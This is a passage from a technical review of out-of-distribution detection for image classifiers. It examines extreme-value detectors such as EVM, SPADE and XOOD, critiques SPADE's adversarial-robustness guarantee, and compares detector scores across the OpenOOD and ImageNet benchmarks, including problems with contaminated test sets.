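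OpenMax keeps the trained network and changes only its last step. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, describe a method that replaces the classifier, although it can take its features from a frozen network. It fits a separate Weibull distribution around every training point x_i. The data for the fit are half the distances from x_i to the nearest points of other classes, which give a rough idea of how far the class of x_i extends. The estimated probability that a new point x belongs with x_i is

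exp(−[‖x_i − x‖/λ_i]^κ_i)

The method scores each class by the highest probability that any of its points gives the input. If no class reaches a threshold, the method labels the input "unknown". To save computation, it drops points that other members of their class cover with a probability of at least 50%.

Rudd and colleagues tested the Extreme Value Machine on ImageNet, using 4,096 features from AlexNet. They began with 50 classes, added more in groups of 50 and mixed up to 200 unknown classes into the test images. The method did far better than an older one that puts a threshold on the distance to each class average. However, after tuning, they used 33,998 neighbours for each fit, about half of the 64,817 training points in the first batch. A limit theorem for extremes does not justify treating half the data as a tail, so the Weibull formula was in effect just a flexible curve.

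Rudd and colleagues admit that the number is surprising. They argue that the relevant measure is the number of neighbours per feature and per class, which they put at 0.17 for both ImageNet and a test on handwritten letters. However, the letter test used 75 neighbours, 16 features and 15 training classes, which gives 0.31.

Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, object that the method has no setting that fixes the false-alarm rate. They also object that it fits the smallest distances with the limit distribution for a single extreme, although the theorem for values beyond a threshold gives a GPD. The same objection applies to OpenMax.

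Vignotto and Engelke's main criticism of the Extreme Value Machine is that distances between known classes give no information about unknown ones. If one known class lies far from all the others, the Extreme Value Machine accepts any new point within a wide area around that class. Vignotto and Engelke built such a case from two-dimensional normal distributions, with three known classes and a clearly separate unknown class. The Extreme Value Machine had an AUROC of only 0.853.

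They propose two detectors that ignore the class labels. The GPD classifier uses the distances from a new point to its nearest training points. Around a familiar point in p dimensions, the number of training points within a distance r grows roughly as r^p, and with enough data the nearest ones come arbitrarily close. The negated distances then have an upper endpoint of zero and a shape parameter ξ of −1/p. If the new point lies in an empty region, the nearest distances level off at some positive value and the estimate of ξ approaches zero. A further test flags points in regions where training points are very sparse but not absent.

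The GEV classifier is simpler. It measures the distance from every training point to its nearest neighbour and fits a GEV with negative ξ to the negated distances. It flags a new point whose nearest neighbour is improbably far away, and the operator chooses the false-alarm rate directly.

On the simulated data, the GPD and GEV classifiers had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.999. On medical records with 21 features per patient, where healthy people were familiar and thyroid patients unfamiliar, they reached 0.931 and 0.897. A one-class support vector machine, a standard novelty detector, reached 0.912. The figure for the GPD classifier is the best result from five tail sizes that Vignotto and Engelke compared on the test data.

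Neither detector assigns classes, so either could screen inputs for a frozen network. Vignotto and Engelke did not test this but suggest it as future work. The GPD classifier might have trouble with the large number of features. If 22 neighbours surround a familiar point in 16 dimensions, the theory puts the farthest about 21% further away than the nearest. In 512 dimensions, the difference shrinks to 0.6%, so it would be hard to tell ξ = −1/512 from zero. The features of real images probably fill far fewer than 512 dimensions, which would make the problem smaller.

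### SPADE

SPADE, a detector by Atienza and colleagues, applies the nearest-neighbour idea to a frozen network. It divides the penultimate features h of each image by their length, so that only their direction matters. For every training image, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image of the same class. Then, for each class, it fits a GPD to the distances that exceed a threshold t.

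For a new input, SPADE measures the corresponding distance to each class and uses that class's GPD to convert it into a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the distance is extreme even among the class's large distances. The final score is the lowest of these values, so an input counts as unfamiliar only if it is extreme for every class.

Suppose a digit classifier labels an image "8". The invented numbers below describe the image's distances to two classes, and both tails have ξ = −0.2.

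| Class | Distance | t | σ | Value from the GPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| "3" | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The image is closer to the 8s, but the 3s vary more, so it is less unusual as a 3. If the other digits give higher values, the score is 0.53. A detector with a threshold of 0.90 would accept the image.

Atienza and colleagues also define an abstaining classifier, which uses only the class the network predicted. At the same threshold, it would abstain on this image because 0.92 is above 0.90. It rejects every image that would be rejected using the minimum over classes, and sometimes others. For the images it accepts, it returns the network's prediction.

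Atienza and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that an input is unfamiliar, but a model of familiar images alone can't provide that probability. A threshold of 0.90 rejects a tenth of the familiar images whose distances exceed t, not a tenth of all familiar images. If 2% of the familiar distances in a class exceed t, the false-alarm rate for that class would be 0.2%. The actual rate may be higher, because SPADE fits its tails to training images, which probably lie closer together than new ones. Atienza and colleagues report no false-alarm rates at a chosen threshold, so their results don't show whether the fitted tails are accurate.

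The experiments measure how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet trained on ImageNet. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets, and the other three are far-OOD. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image of any class, without a tail model.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
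|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.53% | 80.66% | 87.78% | 82.81% | 85.21% |
| ODIN | 72.51% | 77.55% | 89.51% | 87.02% | 86.33% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.15% | 68.49% | 76.49% | 94.11% | 77.68% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.80% | 79.30% | 84.62% | 96.06% | 86.38% |
| SPADE | 61.91% | 77.99% | 85.26% | 95.86% | 85.79% |

Atienza and colleagues ranked the detectors by AUROC and FPR95 together, with unfamiliar inputs as the positive class for FPR95, as in OpenOOD v1.5. Plain nearest-neighbour distance came first and SPADE second. SPADE ranked that high because of its results on the far sets, especially Textures. Its average AUROC on the two near sets is 70.0%, behind nearest-neighbour distance (71.1%), ODIN (75.0%) and the MSP (76.6%). On SSB-hard, the simplest output score beat SPADE by more than ten points.

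A single tail fit can't change a ranking, so the differences between SPADE and plain nearest-neighbour distance must come from treating each class separately. Atienza and colleagues suspect that SPADE did worse on ImageNet because each fit uses data from only one class. That can't be the whole explanation, because SPADE roughly matched nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, compared with about 1,000 or more for ImageNet. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 80.70% against 80.32% on near OOD inputs and 81.95% against 82.64% on far ones. The number of classes may also matter, since with 1,000 tails a single bad fit is enough to give an unfamiliar image a low minimum.

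Separate classes helped more in one difficult test, in which a vision transformer classified CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. SPADE had an AUROC of 77.32%, compared with 69.80% for nearest-neighbour distance and 76.50% for the MSP.

The choice of network made a larger difference than the choice between these detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and Places365 scenes as the unfamiliar images, SPADE's AUROC was 72% on a VGG network, 91% on a ResNet and almost 100% on a vision transformer. Atienza and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new top layer on CIFAR. Some of the unfamiliar images, such as those from Tiny ImageNet, therefore resembled images the networks had already been trained to distinguish. Results could be worse for a network trained only on CIFAR.

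SPADE's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers discarded training data. As they reduced the CIFAR-100 training set towards 1% of its size, SPADE's results stayed nearly constant, while those of nearest-neighbour distance fell sharply, especially on near OOD inputs. The estimates of ξ and σ also changed little. This stability would be useful where storing or searching the whole training set takes too much memory or time. However, it isn't clear that the GPD is responsible. At 1%, each class has five images left, too few for a meaningful tail fit. Searching within a class may keep the results stable, because in a thinned-out pool of all classes the k-th nearest image can easily belong to a different class. Testing class-by-class distances without the GPD would settle the question.

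### What SPADE's guarantee covers

Atienza and colleagues describe their method as provably safe against adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The proof assumes that the feature function h has a finite Lipschitz constant K, so moving an image by a distance ε in pixel space moves its features by at most Kε.

Suppose an attacker alters a training image of class c by a distance ε, and the network now labels it c′. Let A be the distance at which the abstaining classifier starts refusing images with the label c′. Let B be a distance that the gap between a training image of class c and one of class c′ exceeds with high probability. If the classifier accepts the altered image, its features lie within A of a training image of class c′. They also lie within Kε of where they started. Together, these two steps must bridge the gap between the classes,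 so Kε + A ≥ B, and therefore

ε ≥ (B − A)/K

An attack that gets past the detector must be at least this large. The theorem gives no protection against larger attacks.

The bound is useful only if B is greater than A. If cats and dogs are very close in feature space while some dogs are far from all other dogs, B − A is zero or negative and any attack might succeed. A large K also makes the bound very small. Deep networks can have enormous Lipschitz constants, so Atienza and colleagues added a second version of the theorem that uses only the constant in the neighbourhood of a given training image.

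For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, they found local constants between about 14 and 16. For their example image, the resulting bound is 0.0016 to 0.0018, which implies a gap B − A of only about 0.025. Digital images normally store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, changing one value by one level moves the image by 0.0039, more than twice the bound. For that image, the theorem therefore rules out only attacks too small to exist in an ordinary image file. It could still apply to an attacker who feeds unrounded numbers directly into the network.

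The probability in the theorem is over a random choice of images, but an attacker can look for unlucky ones, such as a cat that lies unusually close to the dogs. The theorem also concerns distances between features h, while the algorithm divides h by its length. If h is short, a small change in h can produce a large change in its direction, so K has to be the constant of the rescaled features.

In the preprint, Atienza and colleagues made a more basic slip by taking A in the theorem from the true class c, although the classifier tests the predicted class c′. The conference version corrects this. Both versions give ξ = 1 for the exponential type of tail, although their formula requires ξ = 0, but this error affects neither the fits nor the proof.

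The conference version also has a theorem about unfamiliar images that an attacker has altered to look familiar. Its guarantee requires a tail model of the unfamiliar images' distances to the training data, so it can apply to images from a known source, such as house numbers, but not to images from unknown sources that might appear in use.

Experiments with actual attacks support SPADE as a detector, but they don't test the theorem. On CIFAR-10, Atienza and colleagues used an attack that shifts pixel values by 0.001 to 0.004. SPADE's average AUROC was 86.10%, compared with 85.79% for nearest-neighbour distance and 81.96% for the MSP. If the attack shifts all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, as is usual, even the smallest shift moves the image by 0.055, about 30 times the bound in the example.

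SPADE's AUROC fell only from 92.49% to 91.64% when a strong attack also tried to keep the altered image close to its nearest training neighbour. The AUROC was still about 86% for attacks of 0.0001 per value, which barely change an image. Attacks that weak should succeed only on images that were already close to a decision boundary, so much of the score may reflect how well SPADE recognises borderline images.

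Proofs in this field often depend heavily on an assumption. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) proves that its score, GEM, performs as well as an ideal detector if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. On CIFAR-10, GEM's FPR95 was 37.21%, while the energy score, which has no such guarantee, did better, at 33.01%. On CIFAR-100, GEM did much better than the energy score, but its FPR95 of 57.03% was almost the same as the Mahalanobis detector's 57.01%.

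### Extreme activations without a tail model

Some detectors have "extreme value" in their name or description but fit no extreme-value distribution. *XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) records the smallest and largest value that enters each activation layer of a network, so a network with 30 such layers gives 60 numbers per image. One version of XOOD makes the distributions of these numbers more symmetrical and then computes a Mahalanobis distance from the training average. Another trains a logistic regression on ordinary and distorted images, using the classifier's mistakes as substitutes for unfamiliar inputs.

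Berglind and colleagues found that the layer maxima of unfamiliar images could be either unusually high or unusually low. A distance from the average detects both, which is a practical reason not to look only at the upper tail, even though a GEV might seem the natural model for the largest value in a layer.

XOOD detects unfamiliar images very well when they differ from the training images in texture or style, but badly when they differ only in content. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 99.3% on house numbers, compared with 89.9% for the MSP. On CIFAR-100 images it reached only 70.7%, compared with 89.3% for the MSP. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC fell to 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. Berglind and colleagues argue that rejecting such similar images would limit how well the classifier generalises.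 That may be right for a wolf and a dog, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect new classes.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine the XOOD distance with nearest-neighbour distance between penultimate features. The nearest-neighbour part divides the features by their length and so loses information about their size. The layer extremes restore some of it. COMBOOD adds the logarithm of a normal density, computed from the extremes, to a multiple of the negative logarithm of the nearest-neighbour distance. These are the resulting AUROCs:

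| Familiar data | Nearest neighbour, near / far | COMBOOD, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64% / 92.96% | 91.13% / 94.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18% / 82.40% | 78.76% / 85.86% |
| ImageNet | 80.81% / 98.01% | 81.38% / 98.44% |

The extremes help most on far OOD inputs, as the XOOD results suggest. Adding them made detection worse on near OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. In a separate test on scanned documents, Rajasekaran and colleagues reduced wrong decisions from 79 to 39 out of 500.

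Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, come closer to a peaks-over-threshold method. They set a threshold slightly above nearly all the penultimate-layer activations of held-out familiar inputs. For image classifiers, the threshold is 1.1 times the 99.999th percentile of these activations. For a new input, they compute how far each activation exceeds the threshold and take the square root of the sum of the squared excesses. They add a multiple of this number to an existing score that rises with unfamiliarity, such as the negative MSP. They use the excesses directly and do not fit a GPD to them.

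The method targets a failure in which many networks become more confident, instead of less, when someone multiplies one measurement in a patient's record by 1,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prove that when confidence approaches certainty in this way, and the last layer is linear, at least one penultimate activation must grow without limit. On intensive-care records, with a ResNet for tabular data, the extra term raised the AUROC of the MSP from 13.2% to 93.6%. With a transformer, which was less overconfident to begin with, the AUROC rose only from 71.7% to 73.5%.

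Tail models barely improved the detection of ordinary images from other collections. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they raised the AUROC of the MSP from 88.4% to 88.7%, and on CIFAR-100 it didn't change. Real photographs apparently seldom push activations in these networks beyond the familiar range. Adversarial images did so often enough on the same CIFAR-10 network to raise the AUROC from 0.2% to 74.4%.

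GradNorm, by contrast, treats large features as a sign of familiarity. The two ideas are compatible because GradNorm adds up all the features, while the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues responds only to activations beyond the familiar range. A clear photograph of a dog can activate many features strongly without pushing any past that range. But a few enormous activations would raise both scores, and GradNorm would treat the input as especially familiar.

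### Tail models for output scores

None of these experiments fits an extreme-value distribution to entropy, KL divergence from uniform or the MSP. OpenMax is the closest of the tail models because it works with logits, but it models distances between them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add extreme activations to an output score without modelling a tail. Atienza and colleagues name a tail model for the MSP as a next step.

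Bendale and Boult decided against fitting a tail model to softmax scores. They called such a fit meaningless because the softmax forces the scores into a logistic distribution. That argument is weak, because a logistic distribution has an exponential tail, which the limit theorems of extreme value theory cover. Their stronger objection is that fooling images get very confident outputs although they are far from all the training data, so no threshold on confidence can exclude them, however well a model describes the tail.

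*The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*, a 2024 survey, gives a more optimistic view, presenting Weibull-type distributions as suitable for the extreme scores of any recognition task. Such a tail is plausible for entropy but not certain, and the only way to know whether a particular classifier's scores fit the formula is by testing them on data.

A useful experiment would measure false alarm rates instead of AUROC, because fitting a single tail can't improve AUROC. Researchers could fit a GPD to the entropies of held-out familiar images, set thresholds for false alarm rates such as 0.1% and 0.01%, and count how many new familiar images exceed them. They could then compare the results with those from empirical quantiles of the same held-out images. Fitting a separate tail for each predicted class could also change the AUROC, but they would need to compare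 it with per-class quantiles to see whether the GPD itself helped.

Such a test needs a lot of data. At a rate of 0.01%, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would produce only about five false alarms, even if the fit used none of them.

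## Benchmark comparisons of detectors

A benchmark tests many detectors under the same conditions. Researchers take a trained classifier, a set of familiar images and several sets of unfamiliar ones, and compute every score from the same logits and features. Any difference in AUROC then comes from the scores and their settings. A score that performs best on one network or one kind of unfamiliar image may do worse than others on another, so how well the result generalizes depends on the range of networks and images the researchers test.

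OpenOOD v1.5 has been the common protocol since 2023. It supplies trained networks, fixed sets of near and far test images, and separate validation images, some of them unfamiliar, for choosing each detector's settings. For ImageNet, the test sets are the five on which Atienza and colleagues tested SPADE. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, ran 28 scores on three of the benchmark's familiar data sets. These single scores had the highest AUROC:

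| Familiar data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour, 90.7% | Gram, 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN, 80.4% | Gram, 86.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Entropy, 83.8% | Energy with SCALE, 93.0% |

Gram checks whether features in several layers occur together as they do in training images. SCALE rescales the penultimate features before computing the energy score. Five different scores won the six tests. Entropy, and therefore also KL(p‖u), won one.

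Combining up to four scores raised the AUROC on near inputs for ImageNet-200 to 88.3%. However, Novello and colleagues chose the combinations using half of the images in each unfamiliar test set. The gain would probably be smaller for someone who doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will come from.

### GEN on six ImageNet classifiers

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested GEN on six published ImageNet classifiers. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. DeiT, Swin and ViT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The last three scores in the table require statistics from the training data. One of them, ViM, lowers the energy score when part of h lies outside the main directions in which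 the training features vary.

| Score | BiT | RepVGG | ResNet-50-D | DeiT | Swin | ViT | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| Entropy | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 83.1 |
| Maximum logit | 78.4 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 87.8 | 94.9 | 80.1 |
| GradNorm | 73.4 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 41.7 | 90.3 | 55.8 |
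| GEN | 80.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| KL Matching | 83.4 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.5 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| ViM | 90.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 96.2 | 90.5 |

GEN had the highest average among the scores that need no training data, although energy and the maximum logit beat it on ViT. The abstract reports an average gain of at least 3.5 points for GEN, but ordinary entropy trailed GEN by less than 3. Using all the probabilities instead of only the largest brought a small gain on all six networks, where entropy beat the MSP by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

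The energy score depended much more on the network. It was the best of the output scores on ViT, but almost 7 points behind the MSP on ResNet-50-D and DeiT. GradNorm did worse than guessing on three networks. On DeiT, it ranked a random unfamiliar image as more familiar than a random familiar one about two times in three. The likely cause is GradNorm's feature term, since its output term, total variation, should behave much like the other output scores. Unfamiliar images probably have larger features than familiar ones in those networks.

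KL Matching performed nearly as well as GEN on average and much better on BiT. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, KL Matching accepted 56% of the unfamiliar images on BiT, compared with 79% for the MSP and 81% for GEN. GEN therefore had a worse FPR95 than the MSP on BiT, although its AUROC was better.

The Mahalanobis detector's average lead of 7 points over the MSP depends partly on the choice of test images. It led by 15 points on ImageNet-O and 9 on Textures, but by only 3 on OpenImage-O and 2 on iNaturalist. ImageNet-O consists of images from other classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet class, as Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a newer benchmark. Selecting images this way puts confidence scores such as the MSP at a direct disadvantage.

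Another problem is that tests on these same four sets guided the choice of GEN's settings. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SUN and Places, two collections of scenes that had not been used for that choice. GEN's AUROC was 83.9% and the MSP's was 83.1%, so GEN's lead shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. KL Matching (82.0%) and the Mahalanobis detector (80.6%) both fell behind the MSP.

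### Twenty-two scores on two kinds of network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included newer feature scores in a study posted in November 2025 and since revised, and tested whether the differences between scores could be due to chance. They compared 22 scores on classifiers for four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet. They trained a VGG-13, which is a convolutional network, from scratch by three methods, and fine-tuned a ViT from pretrained weights. The scores included GEN, energy, GradNorm, the MSP and the maximum logit, but not KL Matching.

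The unfamiliar images came from six collections of scenes, textures and house numbers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text in a common space, to compute four measures of distance between each collection and the familiar data. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the collections into near, mid and far groups. House numbers, for example, are in the mid group for the CIFAR classifiers and the far group for TinyImageNet. "Near" here means the closest of these six collections, which is a looser standard than in OpenOOD, where CIFAR-100 is the near set for CIFAR-10.

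They measured performance by imagining a user who accepts the most confident inputs first and gradually accepts more. AURC averages the share of errors among the accepted inputs. AUGRC averages the number of accepted errors as a share of all inputs. In the OOD tests, every unfamiliar image counted as an error and the familiar images were only those that the classifier had labelled correctly. If π is the share of unfamiliar images, the definition gives

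AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

For a fixed set of images, AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. AURC can rank them differently because it gives more weight to errors at high confidence.

The statistical analysis uses ranks because the raw values differ too much between data sets to average. It ranks the 22 scores within each block, which is one combination of training set, training method, unfamiliar set and measure. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than expected by chance. If they do, Conover tests compare the scores in pairs, and the researchers look for groups in which no pair differs significantly.

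Suppose energy has the best average rank and differs significantly from CTM, while the maximum logit doesn't differ significantly from either. Energy and the maximum logit then form one group, and the maximum logit and CTM form another. The first is the top group because it contains energy, the detector with the best average rank.

These scores appeared most consistently in the top groups:

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
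|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified familiar images | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM measures the angle between h and the class averages, and fDBD measures the distance from h to the boundaries where the predicted class would change. NNGuide adjusts the energy score based on how similar h is to its nearest training features. Residual is the length of the part of h outside the main directions of the training features, and kernel PCA error extends this idea to curved surfaces. pNML uses features and probabilities to estimate how much the prediction could change if the input were added to the training data.

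On VGG-13, the probabilities were the best source of information for detecting misclassifications, the geometry of the features was best for far OOD inputs, and the logits were best for tasks in between. The ViT did not follow this pattern. The two models differed in both pretraining and architecture, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in results.

The evidence for including scores in the top groups is stronger than the evidence for leaving others out. Comparing 22 scores in pairs takes 231 tests, and at the 5% level about 12 would show a difference by chance even if all the scores were equally good. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier corrected for this, every top group kept its members, but some could gain new ones. Treating AURC and AUGRC as separate blocks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because both measures use the same images and scores.

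When FPR95 replaced both measures, the AUGRC winner stayed in the top group in 83% of the 48 OOD comparisons, although the average top group grew from 2.5 to 4.1 scores. Merging mid and far inputs obscured the winners more. For the ViT on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied in the merged far category, but when the categories were separate, kernel PCA error clearly led for mid inputs, and Residual and ViM clearly led for far inputs.

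Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the top-performing detectors to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average and the averages align with the last layer's weight vectors. CTM did best on strongly collapsed networks, which makes sense because a class average then describes its members well. The fine-tuned ViTs had collapsed much less.

They also trained a model on the VGG-13 results to recommend scores for a new network from eight measurements of collapse. On a ResNet-18, the best score on its shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible AUGRC than CTM, the strongest fixed choice. However, the shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores, so a user would still have to choose among them. Random shortlists of the same length are a fairer comparison. On near inputs, the gap to the best possible score, in the paper's AUGRC units,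 was 0.93 for the recommended lists and 1.46 for random ones. On far inputs, the gaps were 0.50 and 1.43. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, the recommendations did about as well as random lists.

### Whether a better classifier makes a better detector

Sagar Vaze and colleagues (2022) studied open-set recognition, which means sorting known classes while rejecting new ones, and found that more accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting new classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, object that such studies compared different architectures and tested only a few detectors. A larger or better-designed network could improve both accuracy and detection without one causing the other.

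Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial images, which also compresses the differences between logits, so their lower accuracy may not be why detection was worse. The decline is too small to count against accurate classifiers in general, but it shows that a recipe can raise accuracy without improving detection.

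The choice of recipe affected some detectors much more than others. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely and were close to their best on the original recipe. Gram had an average rank of 6.5, with a narrower spread. MSP and KL Matching ranked low. As accuracy rose above the original level, GEN lost almost no detection performance and KL Matching lost none. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the recipe or the detector alone.

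The ranks come from averages over near and far sets, digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images, so they partly reflect performance on easy cases. They also depend on how detectors score familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. On correctly classified familiar images, the MSP had an average AUROC of 90.7%, slightly above nearest-neighbour distance at 89.1%. On misclassified ones, the MSP fell to 67.7%, while nearest-neighbour distance fell only to 84.0%. The distance score's advantage therefore came from accepting misclassified familiar images.

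Comparisons across architectures still largely fit the pattern Vaze and colleagues described, in which more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks on 14 older datasets of unfamiliar inputs, taking the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. Average FPR95 was 57% for a ResNet-50, the least accurate network, and 21% for EVA-02, the most accurate.

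Pretraining could explain part of that gap. Five of the eight networks, including EVA-02, were pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. One of the test sets, ImageNet-OOD, takes its images from the same collection, so these networks may have learned features that help them recognise its classes, even though those classes are not among their final labels.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar sets

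If a classifier was trained on dogs and the "unfamiliar" test set includes a dog image, a detector scores worse for correctly accepting it. If 10% of the set were familiar images, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 9.5% and an AUROC of 95%.

In 2023, Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Mueller and Matthias Hein measured the problem by drawing 400 images from each of 11 popular test sets for ImageNet and removing those that contained an ImageNet object. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, 2,715 of the 4,400 images remained. Only 153 of the 400 images remained from Places, one of the two sources Liu and colleagues had used to check GEN. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images that they inspected one by one.

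Cleaning the data can change the results considerably. The table gives EVA-02's FPR95 with the best of 21 detectors for each set:

| Unfamiliar set | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Average of all 11 sets | 22.6% | 12.2% |

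After cleaning, the best detector by FPR95 changed on seven of the 11 sets. Some of those changes may be noise, because the cleaned samples are small. On SSB-easy, for example, 7.3% is 11 of 151 images. But the drop in error rates is too large and consistent to be due to chance. Published figures for the full sets therefore overstate the detectors' error rates, and the standard protocol still includes SSB-hard and Textures.

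The familiar data contain errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. They found that 655 of these, or 1.3% of the validation set, show something outside those classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray".

An error of 1.3% hardly affects a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images, but it could make a threshold meant to reject 0.1% useless. A tail model fitted to the most unusual of ImageNet's 50,000 validation scores would count some of these images as extreme but familiar, and could set the threshold too high.

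### Objects that never receive a score

Benchmarks can also mislead when they test object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. The OOD score applies only to objects that the detector has marked with a box. If the detector misses a camel on the road, the camel gets no score, and the miss doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supposedly unfamiliar pictures in the usual benchmark contained people and dining tables, which belong to the familiar classes. It also reports that in one test, a detector trained on driving scenes marked nothing in 59% of the pictures, so the published figures described only the rest.

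One study removed the overlapping pictures, sorted the rest by similarity and counted how many labelled unknown objects each score found. The scores included MSP, energy, GEN and several based on features. On near objects, they correctly identified about 14% of the unknowns on average. On the most distant objects, scores based on outputs found about 3% and scores based on features about 9%. AUROC showed no clear trend with distance.

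Near objects were easier to find because they resembled objects the detector was trained to find, but they were also more likely to receive a familiar label. The comparison with the most distant objects is less certain because those tests used detectors trained on driving scenes, while the near tests used detectors trained on everyday photographs. The decline may partly reflect this difference in training data.

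### Which rankings hold up

The 655 mislabelled ImageNet images form a separate, demanding test set. Annotators checked each one for familiar objects, and the images come from the same source as the familiar data, so a detector can't succeed by detecting a change in style. GEN's settings also predate the test. The table shows Rozumnyi and colleagues' results, averaged over their eight networks.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
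|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 79.6% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| ViM | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| GEN | 76.1% | 74.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| KL Matching | 74.7% | 79.9% |
| Maximum logit | 74.3% | 73.9% |
| MSP | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| Energy | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 69.7% | 82.0% |

The normalised versions divide h by its length before measuring distance. The relative version also subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, so that only closeness to a particular class counts.

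GEN still beat the MSP on seven of the eight networks by both measures, although its average gain in AUROC was only 2 points. Entropy also did well when Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven output scores on eight vision-language models that match an image against the names of the classes. It had the best AUROC on five of those models. KL Matching did not repeat its strong results from 2023, barely beating the MSP by AUROC and losing to it by FPR95. GradNorm was not in this test, but it failed on three of the GEN paper's networks and had weak results across training recipes, so little of its original lead remains.

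Neither energy nor the MSP is consistently better. The MSP has a slightly higher AUROC, but energy accepts 5 percentage points fewer unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. Feature distances range from first in the table (normalised Mahalanobis scores) to last (nearest-neighbour distance). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that normalised Mahalanobis won most often on ImageNet, although it rarely reached a top group on their smaller data sets. The clearest result is for a different task, finding the classifier's own mistakes, where probability scores were best on both VGG-13 and the ViT. The MSP's AUROC for that task was 85% across the 56 versions of ResNet-50.

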